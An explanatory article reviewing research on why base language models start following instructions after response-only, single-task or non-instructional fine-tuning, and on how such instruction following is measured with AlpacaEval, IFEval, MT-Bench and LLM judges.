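# Instruction following from response-only and single-task fine-tuning

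## What does a pretrained model lack, and how is instruction following measured?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text from a very large collection of web pages, books and code. The resulting *base model* can continue almost any passage plausibly, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore usually add *instruction tuning*, which is further training on pairs of instructions and good responses, covering many kinds of request. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that base models also begin to follow instructions after training on responses without their instructions, or on a single task such as writing poems from titles, though both seem far too limited to teach this. They called this effect *implicit instruction tuning*. How surprising it is depends on what a base model lacks and how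 instruction following is measured.

### What a base model does with a request

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn, and pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to make the training texts as probable as possible. To generate text, a program picks one token from the model's distribution, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The simplest rule for picking is *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of such rules, points out that each choice is then the best one locally, but the finished text may not be the most likely overall.

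A base model given the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake", an example Hewitt and colleagues use to illustrate this failure. Nothing in pretraining marks the prompt as a request to fulfil. On the web, such a line may appear above a recipe, in a list of similar requests, or in a forum thread that never got an answer. Customers of GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, had the same problem. In *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, Kahn (2022) reported an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at the company: a user who asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back requests to explain climate change and then the big bang to a six-year-old.

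Even a very large base model can keep generating text after it has given the right answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers turn base models into assistants, gives an example from the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly began with George W. Bush, but then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

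Text generation stops when the model produces a special symbol, the *end-of-sequence token*. In pretraining data this token marks the end of a document, and few documents end after one short answer. If the model never produces it, generation continues to a length limit, and a base model often repeats itself until then. In *The Turking Test* (2020), an early test of whether language models could follow written instructions, 10% of greedy outputs on one noun-listing task and 30% on another were repeated copies of the instruction or of the text that came with it.

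### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning takes *n* pairs, each made of an instruction *x* and a response *y*, and adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x_j)$$

This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each response given the instruction. It is small when the good responses are probable. It has the same form as the pretraining loss, except that developers compute it only on the response tokens. Lambert calls this prompt masking, and its purpose is to keep the model from learning to write users' questions. The instruction therefore enters the formula only as a condition, and the formula without it can still be used to train a model on responses alone.

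Both parts sit inside a *chat template*, a fixed set of tags that mark where the user's text ends and the model's response begins. Hewitt and colleagues used a template with a start-of-text symbol, a user tag, the instruction, an assistant tag, the response and an end-of-sequence token, in that order. When someone sends the tuned model a request, the software fills in everything up to the assistant tag, and the model continues from there. Since the end-of-sequence token follows every response in the training data, the model also learns to stop.

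### From large task collections to a thousand examples

The first instruction datasets were large and academic. Around 2021, the FLAN, T0 and Natural Instructions teams rewrote existing datasets for tasks such as summarisation and question answering as instructions with answers, so that one model could train on all of them. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) then introduced InstructGPT, which was trained first on human-written demonstrations (a few tens of thousands, according to Kahn) and then on human ratings of its outputs. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They also preferred InstructGPT to FLAN and T0 on requests from OpenAI's customers, which suggests that academic tasks were a poor sample of what people ask for. The procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data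 of pretraining, so OpenAI suggested that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, turned this idea into a hypothesis and tested it by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on only 1,000 pairs of requests and responses. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for story prompts, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing task collection. The requests varied widely, but the responses shared the style of a helpful assistant. On 300 test prompts, human raters judged the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Bard's in 58%.

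Zhou and colleagues' *superficial alignment hypothesis* holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough. (Later researchers formalized the hypothesis and disputed it.) Zhou and colleagues' smaller experiments, on a 7-billion-parameter model, partly fit this, since making the training set up to 16 times larger did not improve the answers. But variety did matter. Training on 2,000 mixed questions from Stack Exchange gave clearly better results than training on 2,000 "how to" questions from wikiHow, although the two sources may also differ in other ways. This second finding suggests that training on a single task would achieve little.

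LIMA's recipe is now outdated. Lambert says that current practice uses around a million prompts and that large synthetic datasets do best on most tasks, though small, focused datasets can still work for plain chat without harder skills such as mathematics or code. Researchers still use the LIMA dataset, and the implicit-tuning experiments use a version with 1,030 examples, including 30 multi-turn conversations.

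### Scoring a model against its own tuned copy

Responses to an instruction range from useless to excellent, with no natural line between following it and failing to follow it. Hewitt and colleagues therefore measure how often a model beats a copy of itself that went through ordinary instruction tuning. Both models answer the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, which resemble what users typed into the public demonstration of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. A third, stronger model judges each pair of answers and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the *win rate*, and 50% means equal quality.

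Judges of this kind favour long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how badly this can distort the result: merely asking a GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. Their remedy is to fit a regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the probability that model *m* beats baseline *b* on instruction *x* is

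$$\text{logistic}\Big((\theta_m-\theta_b) \;+\; \phi\,\tanh\big(\tfrac{\text{length difference}}{\text{its standard deviation}}\big) \;+\; (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first term represents the general quality of the two models, the second the effect of length, and the third the difficulty of the particular instruction. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the *length-controlled win rate*, which estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. With this correction, the same GPT-4 model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between the resulting ranking of models and human voters' ranking on the website Chatbot Arena also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98.

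Hewitt and colleagues applied this measure to two base models of 7 billion parameters each, Meta's Llama-2-7B and the Allen Institute's OLMo-7B-Feb2024. Without tuning, Llama-2-7B wins 2.4% of the time against its instruction-tuned copy, and OLMo-7B-Feb2024 wins 4.7% of the time against its own. They observed that models score in the low single digits when their outputs are typical of a base model, and higher, for instance above 10%, when their responses are reasonable.

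The judge that produces these win rates is itself a language model, but there is some evidence that it is reliable. In the LIMA study, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, close to the 82% at which crowd workers agreed with each other. Dubois and colleagues found that three different judges ranked five models in the same order, even though judges tend to favour their own outputs. Controlling for length does not fully remove its effect. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), instructions to write more or less still shifted one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. None of these problems could turn a win rate of 2% into 40%, but differences of a few points deserve little weight.

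The weakness of the opponent matters more. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) reports that Llama-2-7B tuned on LIMA's thousand examples wins less than 3% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo, the opponent in the standard version of AlpacaEval. Zhou and colleagues noted that tuning models of this size was more stable with at least 2,000 examples. A model that scores 50% in these experiments has therefore only matched a weak chatbot. A copy of the same model is still the right opponent for finding out what the instructions contribute to training, because it holds everything else fixed. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) instead uses the untuned base model as the opponent, which measures how far training has moved a model from its starting point but not how close it has come to the results of ordinary tuning.

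Greedy decoding also complicates the measurement, because base models loop most under it. Hewitt and colleagues chose it to test whether following the instruction is the most likely choice at each step, rather than something random sampling produces occasionally. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, measured the share of two-word sequences in a text that repeat an earlier one. That share was 47.8% for untuned Llama-2-7B and 15.1% after tuning on Alpaca's instruction data. Tuning on a more repetitive instruction set raised it to 54.1%, so the effect depended on the tuning data. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, also found heavy repetition in the base model's greedy output on open-ended writing, and much less in the chat version's.

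Some of the gap between 2.4% and 50% may therefore come from the model repeating itself or failing to stop, and have little to do with whether it connects an answer to a request. Training on any clean, finite texts could close that part of the gap. When Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA, they avoided the problem by sampling among the likely tokens and penalising repeated ones.

### Checking instructions by program

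Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval, a test that needs no judge. Its 541 prompts are built around 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as writing 450 to 500 words, using no commas, answering in a given language or ending with a certain phrase. Under strict scoring, the program checks the response as written. Under loose scoring, a response also passes if it meets the instructions after the program strips formatting marks or the first or last line, so an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" does not cause a failure. In late 2023, GPT-4 satisfied every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts under strict scoring, and the smaller PaLM 2 S did so in 43.1%.

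A model can do well on one of IFEval and AlpacaEval and poorly on the other. A rambling text on any topic passes IFEval's check for "at least 400 words", while a helpful, well-written answer fails a ban on commas if it contains one. Improving one score also doesn't always improve the other. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), selecting a small, high-quality subset of an instruction dataset improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset still gave better results on IFEval. Very little instruction data may therefore be enough for general helpfulness but not for exact compliance, which a high AlpacaEval win rate can't establish.

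### Why the instruction ought to matter

In the usual account, instruction tuning estimates p(y | x), the probability of a response y given an instruction x. Hewitt and colleagues separate two things a model might learn from this: that the user's text is an instruction to carry out rather than a pattern to continue, and that texts like the response are desirable answers to it. Without instructions in the training data, the loss can directly teach only p(y), the general distribution of good answers. Such data can show a model what recipes, travel advice and short essays look like when an assistant writes them, but not which response belongs to which request. A model trained on it might therefore answer a request for a tiramisu recipe with advice on carbon offsets. If tuning teaches the link from instruction to response, removing that link from the data should break instruction following.

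## Can a model learn to follow instructions from responses alone?

Base models begin to follow instructions after training on responses alone, and their answers come close in quality to those of copies trained on instruction-response pairs. Hewitt had expected this training to produce "a nonsense model". While working on another project, he removed the instructions as an extreme case of poor instruction quality, to confirm that training without them didn't work.

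### Training with an empty instruction

*Response tuning* keeps the responses and the chat template of ordinary instruction tuning but replaces every instruction with an empty string. The loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid \text{empty string})$$

During training, the space between the user tag and the assistant tag is empty. The tuned model first receives text there when someone sends it a real request, so how it uses that text must come mostly from pretraining.

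Hewitt and colleagues applied this to the 1,030 LIMA examples, fine-tuning all the parameters of Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024. They tried between 5 and 20 passes through the data and chose the best number for each method using 56 instructions of their own, which ranged from "What is Samyang Buldak ramen?" to translating a legal clause into German. They then trained each version five times and compared the response-tuned models with the instruction-tuned ones on AlpacaEval. The table gives the average length-controlled win rates, each followed by its standard deviation, and includes two control experiments.

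| Base model | Training | Win rate against instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 2.4% ± 0.14 |
| Llama-2-7B | Response tuning | 43.3% ± 1.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Response tuning with neutral tags | 41.8% ± 0.84 |
| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | None | 4.7% ± 0.57 |
| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | Response tuning | 43.7% ± 1.7 |
| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | Response tuning without restated instructions | 43.3% ± 5.3 |

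On both models, response tuning closes about 86% of the gap between the base model's win rate and 50%. This is only a rough measure of how much of the improvement remains without instructions, because a one-point gain in win rate doesn't represent the same amount of improvement at every level. The remaining gap of six to seven points is several times the standard deviation, so the instructions do contribute something.

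A model that ignored the request would fluently answer some other question, and a judge would rarely prefer that answer to a relevant one. The response-tuned models must therefore be using the request, although their tuning data never paired requests with responses. They do so even under greedy decoding, so the relevant answer is now the most likely continuation.

### Could the training data still contain a hint?

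The template itself might prompt the model to follow instructions, because its tags contain the words "user" and "assistant", and a base model may have learned from web text that an assistant does what a user asks. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues replaced the words with A and B, chose the number of training passes again and trained five new pairs of models. Response-tuned Llama-2-7B then won 41.8% of the time. The meaning of the tags may help slightly, but it cannot explain the rise from 2.4%.

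The responses could also contain the missing instructions, because people often restate a question before they answer it. One LIMA response opens by introducing some common concerns about using tree planting to create carbon offsets, which is nearly the user's question. Training on such responses is something like training on instructions followed by their answers. When the model later gets a real request, it might restate the request and continue from there.

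Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to find 99 responses of this kind among the 1,030 and rewrite them without the restatement. The response about tree planting, for example, now began with its first bullet point. They then trained OLMo-7B-Feb2024 on the edited data, both with and without instructions, and response tuning won 43.3% of the time. This average was almost the same as before, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 5.3 points, much larger than in the original experiment. With so few runs, the true average could plausibly be six or seven points higher or lower. The control therefore rules out restatement as the main cause, but it may still contribute modestly.

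GPT-4 may also have missed some restatements, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. Any coherent response keeps to its topic after the first sentence, so training on responses still rewards a model for making later text fit earlier text. But pretraining rewards the same thing on a vastly larger scale, and it did not make the base model follow instructions.

### A second set of experiments

Another team reached a similar result within weeks. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, first released in October 2024, An, Kim and Kim (2025) also trained models on responses alone. They found that the models responded effectively to a wide range of instructions and their helpfulness approached that of instruction-tuned models.

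An and colleagues then removed the training too. They gave an unmodified base model a prompt containing example responses, again without instructions, followed by a user's request. The model could still answer requests. This is perhaps the most direct evidence that the connection between instruction and response exists before tuning. Fine-tuning might teach the connection indirectly by changing the model's parameters, but a prompt leaves them unchanged, and this one contained no example of a request with its answer.

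### What do the instructions add?

Even if responses alone account for most of the improvement, full pairs give better results, possibly because they teach the model which format suits which request. A request for the capital of a country calls for a few words, while a request for travel advice may call for a list with some explanation. From responses alone, a model can learn that short answers, lists and essays are all acceptable, but not when to use each.

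In an earlier study, *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) found that much of the benefit of instruction tuning comes from learning the form of an answer. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 756 tasks from a later version of the Natural Instructions collection and tested it on 119 others. Each task in the collection has a written definition, worked examples and an input. For classification tasks, they cut the definition down to a list of the permitted labels. For the remaining tasks, which mostly require the model to write text, they deleted the definition. Models trained this way performed almost as well as models trained with the full definitions.

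They also replaced the worked examples with wrong ones, in which the answer had the right form but did not fit the input. This made almost no difference when the model trained on up to 50 items per task. With 200 items, models given correct examples did slightly better.

Kung and Peng compared the tuned model with random guessing to find out where the improvement came from. Before tuning, only 27% of the model's outputs on classification items were permitted labels, and 12.8% were exactly correct. Training on one item per task raised these figures to 97% and 43%. Picking a permitted label at random scored 42.6%. At that stage, the model had learned to produce valid answers but was hardly better than chance at choosing among them. With 200 items per task, its accuracy reached 52%, so it eventually learned more than the format.

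The same problem affected T0, one of the early instruction-tuned models. It scored 34% on these classification tasks, below random guessing, because more than a third of its outputs were not valid labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to the permitted labels, without further training, its score rose to 51%.

These results support the idea that format explains much of what tuning achieves, but they are weaker evidence about response tuning. Kung and Peng tested their models with the same shortened definitions they had used in training, and the models could often infer the task from the accompanying examples. A response-tuned model has a harder task because it must follow a complete instruction, a kind of input that its tuning data did not include.

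A tuned model can also depend heavily on the instructions it is given in use, even though poor instructions during training do it little harm. Kung and Peng tested Alpaca, which had trained on ordinary instructions, with and without full task definitions. On tasks that required writing, its score for overlap with the reference answer fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when the full definitions were removed. Llama-7B, which they trained and tested on the tasks themselves, lost only about three points when they shortened the definitions in both training and testing.

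### Damaging the instructions instead of removing them

Larger and more recent models also tolerate poor instructions in training. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, combined three datasets with about 123,000 examples and varied the share of damaged instructions from none to all. They deleted, replaced, inserted or reordered words, removed function words such as "the" and "of", and added spelling mistakes. Most of these methods affected a quarter of the words in an instruction.

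Llama-3.1-70B trained on undamaged instructions scored 78.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 82.3% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When every training instruction was damaged, it scored 78.6% and 82.0%. The scores of the other three models, which had between 7 and 72 billion parameters, also differed little on most of the tests, and some were slightly higher with the damaged data.

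MMLU and GSM8K are weak tests of what instructions contribute, though. Alajrami and colleagues included solved examples in the test prompts, so even an untuned model could see what kind of answer was expected. Untuned Qwen-2.5-7B scored 74.3% on MMLU, and no version of the training changed that score by more than 0.1 points. If tuning has no effect on a score, damaging the tuning data can't lower it much.

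A smaller experiment in the same study avoids this problem. Alajrami and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a version of the Alpaca data with answers written by GPT-4, and measured how often the model gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The untuned model did so 33.5% of the time. Training raised the figure substantially, to 60.2% with the original instructions and 61.3% with all the words in each instruction shuffled, so word order made almost no difference.

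But a shuffled instruction still contains all its words, and a reader can usually guess the task from them. Alajrami and colleagues also left any material that came with the instruction, such as a paragraph to rewrite, unchanged. Their models could therefore still learn the connection between request and response.

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of bad instruction, paired with the same responses, to test how much of an instruction's meaning has to remain. In one version of LIMA, they turned each instruction into a string that looks like nonsense to a person but still lets a language model recover the original. They shuffled the words and inserted exclamation marks, then ran a search program that repeatedly changed one token at a time, keeping the change that made two existing chat models most likely to reconstruct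 the original text.

A sentence about the share price of a company called GoldMine became a mix of program code, German and word fragments, in which "stock", "Inc." and "20%" were still visible. Such strings keep much of their meaning. When Duan and colleagues described invented people and things in such strings, five models that weren't used in the search answered 80% of questions about them correctly. The models scored 98% with ordinary text and 54% with text that had only gone through the initial shuffling.

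Training on these garbled instructions worked about as well as training on normal ones. In AlpacaEval comparisons against the same base model trained on readable instructions, the models trained on garbled ones won 49.8% of the time for Llama-3-8B, 47.1% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.2% for Llama-3-70B. Duan and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the instructions in both versions because the search could not handle long ones. Performance became much worse when they prevented the search from using any of the original words, so the result doesn't show that instructions are unnecessary. The models seem to have picked out the meaningful words and ignored the rest.

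### How large is the gap on stronger models?

Duan and colleagues also repeated the response-tuning test on newer models than Hewitt and colleagues had used. They trained one version of each model with an empty instruction and another with random tokens in place of the instruction. They tested all four versions on MixEval, which selects questions with known answers from existing datasets to resemble what people ask online. The scores are percentages.

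| Training instructions | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 55.7 | 60.5 | 76.0 |
| Garbled but recoverable | 54.7 | 60.5 | 74.8 |
| Empty | 51.6 | 58.2 | 63.1 |
| Random tokens | 49.9 | 52.6 | 62.7 |

Garbled instructions lowered scores by at most 1.2 points, while empty ones lowered them by 2.3 to 12.9. Random tokens gave the worst result on every model. The benefit therefore comes from the meaning of the instruction, not from simply having text in the user's position. Models trained with empty or random instructions also did clearly worse on AlpacaEval than those trained with garbled ones.

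The loss varied by type of question. Llama-3-8B did better on multiple-choice questions after training with empty instructions, scoring 57.9% against 54.5%, but fell from 58.3% to 46.7% on questions that required a written answer. Llama-3-70B did worse on both. Its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 82.9% to 68.5%, and its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 81.7% to 48.4%. The model probably still had the knowledge but did not use it well, or gave its answers in an unsuitable form, since a thousand examples are unlikely to have erased that much knowledge.

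The gap between training with readable instructions and training with empty ones is about three times as wide for Llama-3-70B as for Llama-3-8B. The larger model still gave better answers than the smaller one after training with empty instructions.

Part of this gap may come from how Duan and colleagues trained their models. They trained every version with the same settings and 10 passes through the data, whereas Hewitt and colleagues chose the number of passes separately for response tuning. Settings that work well for paired data may work less well for responses alone, and this could affect a 70-billion-parameter model differently from a small one. Duan and colleagues also report only one score for each combination, without the variation between training runs. The 12.9-point difference is therefore a reason to doubt that the gap disappears with size, but it doesn't establish that the gap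 grows.

Another of their experiments shows that training on instruction-response pairs can teach a model something that training on responses alone cannot. They trained four models on solutions to mathematics problems and tested them on garbled problems. The models solved an average of 31.8% if the training solutions came with garbled problems, 20.6% if they came with readable problems and 14.5% if they came alone. Training on the garbled problems with their solutions had taught the models to read an unfamiliar kind of input. Response tuning works for ordinary requests because a base model can already read English, but it helps less with a form of instruction that pretraining did not cover.

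The base models in these response-only experiments all date from 2024 or earlier. It is still unclear how much current base models would lose from fine-tuning without instructions, particularly at the largest sizes, where there is the least evidence.

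## Does the training text have to consist of answers?

Response tuning removes the instructions, but the model still trains only on answers to requests. In *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, Xie, Syu and Lee (2024) instead trained base models on web articles whose second halves had been replaced with new ones written by a chat model. The models became much better at answering questions, although the training text contained almost no questions with answers. Training on the original articles had no such effect.

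### Articles finished by a chat model

Xie and colleagues took 80,000 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They cut each text at a random point in its middle half and sent the first part, without any instruction, to the chat model GPT-4 Turbo, which usually continued the article. In the training data, they used the first part as the instruction and the continuation as the response. This trains a model to continue a passage, which a base model already does.

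The test was MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. The last column of the table gives the score of the chat version that the model's developer released.

| Base model | Untuned | Original articles | GPT-4 continuations | Developer's chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.73 | 3.57 | 7.29 | 6.84 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.88 | 3.82 | 5.12 | 6.27 |
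| Llama-3-8B | 5.50 | – | 7.03 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.71 | – | 8.18 | 8.63 |

Mistral-7B nearly doubled its score and overtook Mistral AI's first chat version of the model. Llama-2-7B gained only just over one point. Continuations from weaker chat models helped Llama-2-7B less. It scored 4.93 with text from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4.59 with text from Llama-2's chat version.

The runs on the original articles used the same collection and the same number of texts, and both models' scores fell slightly. More training on web text therefore does not improve instruction following, so the gain must come from something in the chat model's prose.

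In one example, untuned Llama-3-8B was asked for the root cause of an error message from a remote-login program. It wrote as if it were another forum user with the same problem, then repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit. After training on continuations, it explained the error, listed possible causes and suggested steps to try. Failures like the untuned model's probably explain why untuned Llama-3-70B scored lower than the much smaller Llama-3-8B, since the larger model is unlikely to have less knowledge.

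The training added little knowledge. On six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, Llama-2-7B's average score rose from 51.0% to 52.7%, and nearly all of that rise came from TruthfulQA. The model's score on school maths problems stayed at about 14%.

### Were there instructions in the continuations?

GPT-4 Turbo might have included questions and answers in the articles. To check, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o inspect 2,000 of the continued texts. It flagged 0.7% as instructional and 8.3% as containing dialogue. It also flagged 0.5% of a set of randomly generated articles, which should contain no instructions, so many of the flagged texts are probably false alarms. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 training texts, removing everything GPT-4o flagged lowered Mistral-7B's score only from 6.28 to 6.26.

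GPT-4 Turbo sometimes summarised the article or guessed what the user wanted, instead of continuing the article. Xie and colleagues removed about 7,000 such cases from the 80,000 and trained Mistral-7B again. It scored 7.31, almost the same as before.

These checks rule out hidden question-answer pairs as the main cause. But every training example is still a message to a chat model and the model's reply, and no filter can change that. GPT-4 Turbo may finish an article much as it answers a question.

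A comparison with real instruction data suggests that which model wrote the training text matters more than whether the text consists of answers. Mistral-7B scored 5.67 after training on the 52,000 instruction-response pairs of the original Alpaca dataset, whose answers came from an older OpenAI model. It scored 6.56 with answers from GPT-4, and 6.75 with only 10,000 article continuations from GPT-4 Turbo. Changing the model that wrote the answers therefore raised the score by 0.89 points, while replacing the answers with continuations raised it by another 0.19, which may be noise. Xie and colleagues averaged each score over three rounds of generating answers, but they don't report how much scores vary between training runs.

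### News in an assistant's tone

An and colleagues ran a similar test but gave the model no first half to continue. They response-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 passages from news articles, and GPT-4 graded its answers to 800 instructions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, factuality, clarity, depth and engagement. The overall score was 3.24, compared with 2.12 for the untuned model and 3.70 for the same model response-tuned on LIMA. (The five separate scores average 3.35, so one of the printed figures is probably wrong.) Response tuning on Dolly, a set of 15,000 instruction-answer pairs written by people, scored 3.39, only slightly better than the news passages.

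The model's answers were short, and its lowest score was 2.47, for depth. Its instructions for a French omelette began with melting butter and then pouring in "the egg mixture", which they had not mentioned before.

GPT-4o had first rewritten the passages, though, following a prompt to remove headings and other clutter, make the text easier to read and adopt "a friendly and conversational assistant style". The results still read like news. One passage covers a survey about employees' posts on social media, and another covers a small sculpture in Edinburgh. An and colleagues did not train a model on the unedited articles, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the news from that of the rewriting. Since training on original web articles didn't help Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, the rewriting probably accounts for most of the effect.

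### What does a chat model's prose add?

Chat models write tidy text that stays on its subject and ends, while scraped web pages contain menus, disclaimers and abrupt breaks. A base model might therefore improve simply by learning to write cleanly and stop. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the original-article runs, because those articles also end and should give the model some practice in stopping. However, web articles are messier and often longer than chat-model text, so the control is not conclusive.

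The other possibility is that the base model picks up a chat model's habits, such as addressing the reader, explaining things directly and breaking an explanation into steps. Several later studies confirm that models copy such habits readily. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier learned to tell a Llama model's outputs from a Gemma model's with 96.5% accuracy. After both base models were trained on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT, accuracy fell to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Conversely, when two copies of one Qwen base model were each trained on text from a different chat model, a classifier could tell their outputs apart with 98.9% accuracy.

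A model copies some grammatical patterns from its training text. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, each on text from one of five larger models. They tried to identify which larger model had produced each copy's training text from the copy's typical sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. This worked in 51% to 71% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

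Such patterns can also survive further training. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined twelve public models descended from models trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Other groups had since trained these models further, most of them with reinforcement learning. The method used only the text the models now produce, and it still identified R1 as the source for all twelve. It found no such link for the two base models that had not been trained on R1's answers.

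The changes go beyond style, and they don't always bring a model closer to the one that wrote its training data. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mixtral models on answers that these models had written to the ordinary Alpaca prompts. In some cases the average answer more than doubled in length, and one measure of toxicity rose by up to 40%. Some models became less biased on a test of social stereotypes even though the model that wrote their training data was more biased. When used as judges, the fine-tuned models also gave verdicts closer to those of the model that had written their data.

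*Subliminal learning*, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's unrelated text, is unlikely to explain the continuation results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to internal features specific to one model and finds that it carries over less reliably between different models. GPT-4 and Mistral-7B come from different companies, so Mistral-7B more likely learned from visible features of the text.

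None of these studies tested whether the copied habits make a base model follow instructions. Response tuning works with LIMA, where people wrote most of the answers, and with Dolly, where people wrote all of them, so a chat model's prose isn't strictly necessary. Human answers and a chat model's continuations may share a feature that most web articles lack, such as explaining something directly to a reader. One way to test this would be to train on clear, well-organised human prose that doesn't answer a question, such as encyclopedia articles. If the model then followed instructions, clean structure would be enough.

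### Does GPT-4 simply reward its own style?

GPT-4 graded the MT-Bench answers, and a version of GPT-4 also wrote the continuations. If GPT-4 favours text that resembles its own, a model could raise its score by imitating GPT-4's style without following instructions any better.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed that this bias exists. They trained copies of Mistral-7B on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the copies against each other. For each copy in a pair, they calculated how far its win rate with its own source as judge exceeded its average win rate across the pair's two sources, as a percentage of that average. On AlpacaEval's questions, the bias between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 was 18.4%. If the average is 50%, a copy wins about 59% of the time when its own source judges and 41% when the other model does. The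 bias between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero.

Style and layout account for much of the bias. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style, the bias between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the format reduced it to 9.8%. The bias was also weaker when the judge was a different model from the same family as the source, averaging 8.9% for closely related versions and 2.8% for older ones. Xie and colleagues' setup resembles this case, because they used different versions of GPT-4 as writer and judge. A bias of this size is unlikely to turn a score of 3.73 into 7.29.

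Xie and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by having three versions of Anthropic's Claude write continuations for 10,000 articles. Unlike GPT-4 Turbo, Claude received a short instruction to continue the text. Mistral-7B scored between 6.45 and 6.87 after training on Claude's continuations, and 6.75 after training on the same number from GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore graded models trained on Claude's text about as highly as the one trained on its own, even though the two write differently. According to *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT tends to use headings, bold text and words such as "certainly", while Claude's formatting is plainer.

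Llama-3-70B also improved greatly with Claude's text, from 2.71 to at least 7.38. Llama-3-8B hardly improved, from 5.50 untuned to 5.51, 5.56 and 6.16 with text from the three Claude models, although it had reached 7.03 with GPT-4's text. It was trained on eight times as much text from GPT-4, so the amount of text, its style or both may explain the difference. For this model, GPT-4's bias toward its own style remains a possible explanation.

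The Claude runs also don't show whether GPT-4 favours the prose of chat models in general. In another experiment, An and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct polish the training answers to make them clearer, better organised and friendlier. The GPT-4 judge preferred the Llama-3.1-8B response-tuned on polished answers to the one trained on the originals 63% of the time for LIMA and 66% for Dolly, but only 49% for Alpaca, whose original answers were already written by GPT-4. Polishing may have made the answers more useful, or only made them look more like a chat model's.

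Human raters could settle this, but none graded the models trained on continuations or news. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their models may only mimic the style of GPT-4 and Claude, and they call for expert evaluation. The closest human evidence comes from ordinary response tuning. An and colleagues had three students rate answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The students found 87% of the answers acceptable when the model was response-tuned on LIMA, and only about 5% when it was untuned. People can therefore also see improvements this large, at least when the training text consists of answers.

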